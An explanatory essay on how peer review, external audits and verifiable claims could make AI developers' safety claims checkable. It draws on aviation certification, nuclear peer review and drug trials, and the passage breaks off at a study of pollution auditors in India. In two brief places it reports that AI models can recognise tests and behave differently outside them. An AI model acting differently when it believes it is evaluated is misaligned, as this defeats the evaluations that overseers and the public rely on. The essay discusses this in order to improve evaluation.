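# Peer review, external audit and verifiable claims as requirements for trustworthy AI

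## What the three requirements ask of an AI developer

Peer review, external audit and verifiable claims let people outside a company check what it says about its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In peer review, experts who did not produce a piece of work, or run an operation, judge it for others in their field. In an audit, someone systematically examines records, systems and practices to tell others whether stated information is accurate or whether an organisation meets a standard. A verifiable claim is precise enough, and backed by enough accessible evidence, for someone other than its author to check. Pressure for such checks on AI has grown. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes for bringing in outside assessors.

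The three requirements involve outsiders because the developer knows much more about its model than anyone else does. It knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran, which of them went badly and which safeguards are switched on. A hospital buying the model, an insurer pricing a policy or a government deciding whether to use it knows mostly what the developer chose to publish. The developer also benefits from a favourable account, since it judges whether its own product is ready while competing on speed and market position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the best current capability. It notes that careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones make similar claims at lower cost, and that buyers struggle to tell them apart. Some insurers have excluded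 harms from AI from their coverage.

### Claims, checks and checkers

A claim here is any assertion about an AI system or the organisation behind it. Claims range from those that are easy to test to those that hardly mean anything. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), which introduced the "verifiable claims" framing, gives examples that run from a promise to follow stated data-usage protocols to a promise to act in line with society's interests. An outsider with the protocols and the access logs could catch a developer breaking the first promise, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking the second. The report calls a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and argument can make it more or less likely. That is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof.

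Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures or characterises a system or its developer. For example, running a model through a set of hacking exercises is evaluation, while confirming that the developer reported the score correctly is verification. Standards bodies also distinguish claims by the time they refer to, which matters a good deal for AI. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, in its entry *verification*, applies the word to events that have already occurred and results already obtained. BSI, the British standards body, in its page on *conformity assessment*, uses the time a claim refers to in order to distinguish verification from validation. "The model scored 4 per cent on this test" is a claim about the past, whereas "The model will not help attackers" is a forecast that no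 record of past results can fully confirm.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity Assessment* (2019), an international standard for bodies that check claims, distinguishes internal (first-party), collaborative (second-party) and independent (third-party) bodies. In ISO's draft auditing guidelines (2025), a first-party check is a company examining itself, and a second-party check is typically a customer examining its supplier. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. Employees can see the training data and the unfinished models, but they work for the organisation being audited. A customer has its own money at risk and may care only about its own use of the product. A third party has the most credibility but usually the least access.

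Even an independent auditor needs something to examine. A system is auditable when its developer makes an audit possible by keeping records, providing access and maintaining stable versions. American law requires makers of medical devices to keep their design process auditable, and they maintain a file that documents each stage. AI teams work faster and more loosely. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, observe that documents are often spread across teams or missing, and that changing one part of a machine-learning system tends to change how the rest behaves. An auditor who arrives after launch may find that nobody recorded why the team chose a dataset and that the model has changed since it was tested.

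### Two starting points in 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* came out in January 2020, and most of its authors worked at Google. By then, journalists and academics had audited a number of AI products from outside. One audit found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men in commercial facial analysis. But these audits tended to come after a product had harmed people, and the auditors could see only its outputs. Raji and colleagues wanted companies to audit during development, with a team of employees who could see everything.

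The paper's internal audit procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates them with a hypothetical photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. In scoping, the auditors review the product's intended use and the company's declared ethical principles. In mapping, they work out who built what and list ways the product could fail. Even this harmless product would exclude some people with autism and people from cultures where people don't smile for photos. In artifact collection, the auditors gather documents on the data and model, and sometimes have the product team write missing ones. They then test for the risks they ranked highest. In reflection, they compare the results with the declared principles, which can lead to the product being dropped. Because the example is hypothetical, the paper shows how such an audit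 would run but offers no evidence that audits change what a company sells. Its more lasting point may be that an internal audit produces documents that third parties can use later.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* followed in April 2020. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier, with people from universities, AI companies and civil society. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. The group started with trust in general, then narrowed its subject to testable claims, partly in response to reviewers. The paper drew a comparison with flying, where passengers' trust comes from the engineering, laws and institutions around an aircraft and has little to do with the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

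The report makes ten recommendations in three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms work on people's incentives and make their conduct visible. In third-party auditing, for example, an outsider gets privileged and secure access to information that a company cannot publish, and reports whether the company's claims are accurate.
- Software mechanisms concern a particular system. An audit trail logs the steps of its design, training and operation, much as a flight recorder logs a flight, so that an investigator can trace what happened.
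- Hardware mechanisms concern the chips. If companies measured their use of computing power precisely and in a standard way, an auditor might notice that a company has far more of it than an audited project reportedly used, and ask what the rest was doing.

All this was work still to be done. The report acknowledges that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems, and it promises only incremental improvements. Outside reviewers commented on parts of the report, but the full text never went through formal peer review.

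### One claim, checked in three ways

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "does not give meaningful help with cyberattacks". Nobody can check that claim, because it doesn't specify who gets the help, what they could do without it, which version of the model they use, or whether its safeguards are on. A checkable version might read: "With its release safeguards on, version 3.1 raised the share of assigned intrusion tasks that computer-science students completed in a day by less than five percentage points, compared with students who had only a search engine." The details are invented, but a test could show a claim this specific to be false.

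A peer reviewer would read about the experiment in a paper or in the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The reviewer would want to know whether students are a fair stand-in for the attackers who matter, whether there were enough of them to detect a difference of five points, and why the threshold is five points. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) consider the nearest equivalent, a summary of outside testers' attempts to get dangerous help from a model. They say that judging it requires the test protocol, the threshold with the reasoning behind it, and the scope of the test set, and they report that developers almost never publish the first two. They also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish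 tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so the reviewer would need to ask about that too. But a reviewer can rarely check more than the text, and could not tell from the manuscript if the developer had run the trial four times and written up only the most flattering run.

An auditor could find the other three runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists many things a company might open to an auditor, and many of them bear on this claim. Test logs, prompts and scoring rules show whether the trial went as described. The history of saved model versions shows whether the version the students used is the one now on sale. The auditor can test the released model and also a variant with few safeguards, since testing a model that refuses every question reveals little about what it can do. Approval emails and interviews with staff may show that someone inside the company disputed the result,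 and monitoring records may show what customers have done with the model since. The assurance level, or how much confidence the conclusion deserves, depends on the auditor's time, methods and, above all, access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals and records, and white-box access provides its full weights (the numbers that training produces) and workings.

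Someone who is neither an auditor nor a peer reviewer would need the tasks, the scoring rules, the exact version of the model and instructions good enough to rerun the trial to confirm the claim independently. Publishing all this is risky when the trial tests cyberattacks, because realistic intrusion tasks with worked solutions are also useful to intruders. Part of the problem could be solved by an attestation, a signed statement from hardware or a person that a particular program, model or process was used. In principle, a chip could sign a record that version 3.1 of a model took a certain automated test and got a certain score, and anyone could check the signature without seeing the questions. They would still have to take someone's word that the test was a good one.

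A developer can satisfy any one of these requirements and fail the others. Referees can accept a paper about a model that no outsider may inspect. An auditor can spend months inside a company and give its board a full report while the public gets only a summary or nothing. A verifiable claim can go unchecked because no customer or regulator demands a check. Even a developer that largely meets all three requirements may leave gaps. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, but key sections of the risk assessment remain redacted and third parties cannot reproduce the safety-relevant results.

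### Why publishing more does not settle it

Making developers publish more increases transparency, but verification is still needed to establish whether the information is true, because a company can publish a false figure. Verification doesn't require a company to publish much, since it can prove a figure to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

Some of the relevant information should also stay confidential, including trade secrets, personal data and, in the cyberattack case, descriptions of safeguards that would help people defeat them. Much of what a developer can publish takes expertise to understand. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives the example of differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to data to protect individuals. A developer might correctly say that it used the technique, and a customer might wrongly conclude that nobody can learn anything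 about her from the model. The technique guarantees only that, up to a set limit, nobody can tell whether her record was in the data.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a middle course for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish their test materials by default. Where publication would create a real risk, they would show the materials to a confidential panel or approved auditors. Where even that is impossible, the claim could stay in the paper as context, but could no longer support a conclusion such as "below the threshold of concern". The last rule seems right beyond conferences too, because it makes the party that wants to be believed bear the consequences of secrecy. But the proposal would bind only authors who submit papers, and a developer can announce a release in a system card without submitting it to a conference.

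Developers still need to publish. Auditors need claims worth verifying, and "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an example from *Frontier AI Auditing*, is too vague. Disclosure rules can force developers to be more definite. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors measure companies against outside standards, so that a company cannot pass by promising little.

### A true claim and a safe system

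Even if everyone accepts the five-point result, it covers only some students, a list of tasks and one version of a model. It doesn't show what professional criminals could do with the model, or what happens when someone later connects it to better hacking tools. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes this as a tension between how verifiable a claim is and how general it is. The narrow properties of a system are easier to verify, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptive claims, such as a score, and normative ones, such as "safe enough". Someone still has to argue that the score means the system is safe enough.

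Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence write that argument down as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim in a safety case for the imaginary model would be that its release does not meaningfully help attackers. The subclaims would be that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers got the model's best performance, that the safeguards hold up against determined users, and that the company will test again when the model changes. The student trial would be one piece of evidence supporting these subclaims. An auditor could confirm that the trial took place and that the numbers are right, but experts would have to judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks. That judgement is hard; CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them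 to.

The top claim may also be the wrong one, or only one of several that matter. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from environmental studies of a power plant that produces electricity without interruption but constantly pollutes its surroundings, so an audit of its reliability would find nothing wrong.

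## The record of aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines have spent decades deciding when a company has shown that something is safe enough. All three fields require evidence that outsiders can examine, and many of their rules followed disasters. The fields differ in who checks the evidence, how much they can see, and what happens when they find a fault.

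### How aviation certifies an aircraft

In the United States, airlines cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants its design a type certificate. Early in the project, the FAA and the manufacturer agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test, inspection or test flight. The company then does this work, and the agency reviews the drawings, analyses and test results and has its own pilots fly the aircraft. It approves the factory and each finished aircraft separately. If a fault appears in service, the FAA can order airlines to fix it or can ground every aircraft of that type.

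Under the rules, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should have a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause such a failure. Regulators derived this target from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That left an allowance of one in ten million hours for systems, which regulators divided among an assumed hundred kinds of catastrophic failure. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, so the risk for the whole aircraft is higher.

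Engineers can estimate the odds that a pump or a sensor will fail from records of how often parts wear out. Software instead fails when it meets a situation that its programmers got wrong, and every copy fails in the same way. Aviation regulators therefore judge software largely by how a company developed it. Under DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, engineers first assign a program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A level A program must meet 71 objectives, a level D program 26 and a level E program none. One objective is to trace the code back to written requirements. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to any level. Level A means that the developers took the greatest care the standard requires,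 and regulators accept that as enough.

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It has no part in certification, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. Its investigators get the flight recorders, the wreckage and the maintenance files, and they can bring in the manufacturer's engineers to work under their direction. The board publishes its findings but can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to order them. International rules make prevention the sole aim of an investigation and leave blame to the courts, partly so that pilots and mechanics will talk to investigators.

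### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and it has long let selected people in industry make some findings on its behalf. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, it gives that power to a whole unit inside a manufacturer. Good Morning America reported that critics say the programme creates a conflict of interest. The company that wants a design approved pays the people who check it for the government.

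On 8 March 2017, the FAA certified the 737 MAX by amending a 1967 certificate. The new aircraft had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS, which pilots' manuals did not mention, relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off. In both cases, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS while the pilots fought to raise the nose. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

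The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews and help from whistleblowers. They blamed the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' secrecy and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a misfiring MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that about 15 more aircraft might crash over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency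 warned pilots and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The transport department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe".

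Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reports that an expert panel found the delegation system effective and concluded that certifying the MAX as a completely new design would not have made it safer. However, the panel had no mandate to investigate, and it acknowledged that it had no specific examples of commercial pressure on the people doing delegated checks. Congressional inquiries did find warning signs. A Senate Commerce Committee file says that about a dozen of the FAA's career safety engineers and managers shared concerns about a different part of the MAX, its rudder cable. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that House investigators found the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

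Accident rates fell for decades while delegation was in use, so it can work. But it depends on the company's employees passing on bad news, and on a regulator with enough expertise to notice when they don't. Both of these safeguards failed with MCAS. In late 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

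### Nuclear power and its visiting colleagues

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants, keeps two inspectors permanently at each, and can fine an operator or shut a plant down. The evidence for a licence is mostly argument and analysis, because nobody can test a power reactor by melting its core. An American operator submits a safety analysis report showing how the plant would withstand a long list of possible accidents. A British operator writes a safety case and must keep it up to date for as long as the plant exists.

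Nuclear power also has literal peer review, in which people who run one plant inspect another. The practice began in response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

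The president's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that meeting the regulations was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, partly out of self-interest, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

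INPO describes how it works in a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Teams that include staff from other utilities visit a plant, watch people work and judge them against standards that often exceed federal rules. The plant's owner gets a written report and an overall numerical score, and INPO later checks that the owner has fixed the problems. If the owner doesn't cooperate, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend the company's membership. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the reports, and the results affect members' premiums.

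The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority and cannot close a plant. It is not a third party in the sense standards bodies use, because most of its board members are chief executives of the companies it evaluates. But it gets frank answers, which it attributes to confidentiality. Members may not share its reports outside their companies or use them to gain a competitive advantage. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows.

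INPO's confidentiality kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's were not public, so people living near the plants did not learn of hazards that the operators had been told about. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at the time, but in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

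The model spread abroad after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It began peer reviews in 1991, and half the world's plants had hosted one by early 2000, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. Since the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO has aimed to visit each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Its teams look at how people run a plant but do not evaluate its design (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). That leaves a large gap, since Fukushima's sea wall was too low and its emergency generators stood where the water could reach them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, sends similar teams of foreign experts to plants and regulators when a government invites them, and usually publishes the reports on plants. Governments also review each other's national reports on nuclear safety.

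INPO credits this system with large improvements. The typical American plant now produces more than 93 per cent of the electricity it could, and workers' radiation doses are near record lows. It is unclear how much of this the system caused, because regulation, training and equipment improved over the same 45 years and there was no comparison group of plants without peer review. INPO acknowledges that the industry is struggling to reach its current goal of halving serious equipment and operating events.

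### What the checks missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, when it tipped over. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of the steel that held it, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) describes a cavity the size of a pineapple and a lining that had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

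The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes warning signs that had been there for years. Plant engineers had recorded rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 1996. Boric acid had clogged the air coolers around the reactor so badly that staff cleaned them 17 times in about six months. A 1990 proposal to cut openings for inspecting and cleaning the lid was cancelled, revived and then put off at least 11 times. In 2000 a crew washed the lid but left some deposits in place, and a manager said the schedule had influenced the decision to stop cleaning.

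The plant's own auditors then praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid thoroughly. They had read the paperwork but had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.

Outsiders did little better. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in 2000 but did not follow them up or tell a supervisor. The agency considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer and so inspected the plant less. In 1993 the NRC had accepted an industry analysis predicting that routine inspections would reveal any leak well before it did serious damage. Neither the NRC nor the industry group that wrote the analysis checked whether Davis-Besse was doing those inspections properly. Other outside reviewers noticed the plant's long history of leaks but did not connect the symptoms.

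One check, a nozzle inspection, did eventually work. After another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles in 2001, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March to inspect Davis-Besse. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to a compromise date in mid-February. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its estimate exceeded the level it normally accepts. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) records that FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency. A jury convicted two people of concealing facts and making false statements.

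INPO's peers afterwards told other utilities in a report that Davis-Besse had put production ahead of safety and that the problem might be wider. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), the public learned of this only because someone leaked the report to the *New York Times*.

In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts on the grounds that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections find very little. Engineering inspections will take place every three years instead of every year. The inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems will also move to every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Operators will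 take over security drills that the NRC used to lead (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, Nuclear News, 2026).

The NRC may be right that some of these hours achieve little. But an inspection may find nothing because the plant is safe, because inspections help keep it safe, or because the inspectors missed something. The NRC based its favourable view of Davis-Besse on records that looked good while acid was dissolving the reactor's lid. The agency has at least ordered a review of the combined effect of the changes, and it can restore inspections if safety declines.

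### Medicine and the raw data

In 1937 the American company Massengill sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had tested the product's flavour and appearance but not its safety. More than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label wrongly called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object in time, the company could sell the drug.

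The United States tightened its drug rules again after the thalidomide disaster. A German company sold thalidomide from 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities. The drug stayed off the American market in the early 1960s because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

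FDA staff now see the plans for a trial before the first person takes a new drug. When the trial ends, the company submits data on individual patients, and the agency's own statisticians rerun the analyses. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare the data with patients' records. The FDA can demand another trial, refuse the drug, limit its use or withdraw it later.

Access to the raw data makes a large difference. In a 2008 paper, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the FDA's judgments of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had reported. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, they had published only three as negative and 11 as if the drug had worked, and had left 22 unpublished. A doctor who read only the peer-reviewed journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

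Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling patients. The entry states what they will measure, so readers can see if the results were never published or the main outcome changed. With a similar register, readers could see that the developer in the earlier cyberattack example ran a trial four times and reported only the best result.

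Software that reads medical scans counts as a device, and the rules for devices are looser than those for drugs. Most makers of AI devices in the United States get them to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. This has the same weakness as amending a 50-year-old aircraft certificate. Reviewers concentrate on what is new, and many small changes can add up to a very different product.

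A medical device maker normally needs new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is poorly suited to software that the maker wants to retrain every few months. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will develop and test each one and what results it must achieve, and assesses the risks. The company can then make those changes without returning to the FDA, but any change outside the plan needs a new application.

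### An AI system in a randomised trial

Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI for breast screening to a standard close to that for a new drug. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI. The software was one fixed version of a commercial product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

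*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reported the trial's main result. The researchers had registered the trial and chosen interval cancers as its primary outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers wanted to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent.

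| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI than without it (ratio 0.88, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI narrowly passed. The range also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

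Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always good. In this trial, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests finding them was useful. But the trial did not measure whether fewer women died, and it tested only one version of one product in one country's well-run programme.

Even with almost 106,000 women, the main comparison rested on only about 175 interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an early analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 at screening with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Measuring rare events takes very large samples, and the failures that worry aviation regulators are about a million times rarer than these cancers.

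### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone tests it, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a perfect record would be very unlikely. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

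Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show it. One failure in the 1,000 would raise that bound to about 4.7 in 1,000.

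The same formula applies to flight hours. To show by testing alone that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 342 years to reach that total, and any significant change to the design would mean starting again.

Engineers get around this by examining the design. Suppose two separate systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, that happens about once in ten billion hours. Showing the rate for one system takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 30 units on a test bench can complete in about 14 months. But multiplying the rates is valid only if nothing can disable both systems at once, so someone has to check the wiring, power supplies and maintenance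 procedures for shared weaknesses. MCAS relied on one sensor, so this calculation could not be applied to it.

Two copies of the same program share every bug, so aviation regulators examine how a company wrote and checked its software. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in 1993. They added that having separate teams each write a version does not solve the problem, because nobody could run enough tests to show that the versions fail independently.

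Suppose that a developer sends its model 10,000 requests for help with a cyberattack and the model refuses every one. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 300 out of a million such requests would succeed, and an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Running a model is much cheaper than flying an aircraft, so a developer could test it millions of times. More tests help only if the formula's assumptions hold, and for AI they often don't:

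- If the 10,000 requests are 100 basic requests, each reworded 100 times, the model may treat all versions of a request alike. The effective sample could then be as small as 100, which gives a bound of 3 per cent.
- If the program that grades the answers spots only half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles.
- Attackers look for the requests that work, so their requests are nothing like a random sample of the tester's.
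- A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.
- When the developer updates the model, the old tests no longer count in full, and nobody knows by how much to discount them.

A larger sample does not fix any of these problems. A developer has to supply other evidence, such as how it chose the test requests, how often people checked the grader, and what other safeguards would stop an attacker who got past the model's refusals.

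### What carries over to AI

MASAI shows that medicine's methods work on AI when the AI has a narrow job. Transpara had a stated use, reading screening mammograms, and follow-up of the women showed whether each reading was right. The researchers could also compare AI with what hospitals already did. A hospital or bank that gives a general-purpose model one defined task could test it the same way.

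The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and although doctors may prescribe it for others, it is clear which uses the evidence covers. Customers, by contrast, use a single frontier model for homework, legal advice, programming and much else. Its developer could also name the uses for which it has evidence, but it would still have to deal with the others, since it sells the model for those too.

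Aviation's use of specifications is harder to apply to AI. DO-178C assumes that engineers can write down what a program should do and trace its code to those requirements. Nobody can fully specify what a good answer to every question looks like, and engineers can't trace the individual weights in a neural network to requirements. Auditors can still examine records of how a developer chose its training data, ran its tests and decided to release the model. But these records are much less useful for predicting the model's behavior than the equivalent records are for flight-control software.

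These fields also rely on slow change. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026. Most frontier models would be obsolete long before such a trial ended. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audits to state the conditions under which their findings expire. The FDA's rule on advance plans for changes may be the most useful one to copy. An AI developer could agree beforehand with an outside assessor on which updates need only a standard set of tests and which need a new review.

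Peer review could suit AI companies because only a few build frontier models and an accident at one could hurt them all. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs peer reviews of American nuclear plants, is similarly small, with 22 members. However, American utilities mostly serve separate regions and have little to lose by showing one another how they work, while AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. INPO also works alongside a regulator that can shut down a plant.

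The greatest difference between these fields and AI may be how much is known about what goes wrong. Aircraft and reactor designers start from long lists of known failures, compiled from decades of accidents and near misses. The nuclear industry had 30 years of reports on boric acid corrosion, yet staff at the Davis-Besse plant still missed it. AI developers have a shorter list, and each new model may have new abilities that add to it. Analysts can also calculate aviation's accident rate and see whether it is falling, because both accidents and flight hours are recorded. Public collections of AI incidents come mostly from news reports, and nobody outside the companies knows the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate.

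## Field data on whether paid auditors report truthfully

An AI developer that lets outsiders assess its models usually decides who they are. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers either invite or hire evaluators, and control the terms in both cases. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model. Similarly, in most other industries the company picks and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. It is hard to measure how many auditors give in to this pressure, because outsiders rarely learn what an honest auditor would have reported, but four economists found a way to do so in India.

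### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

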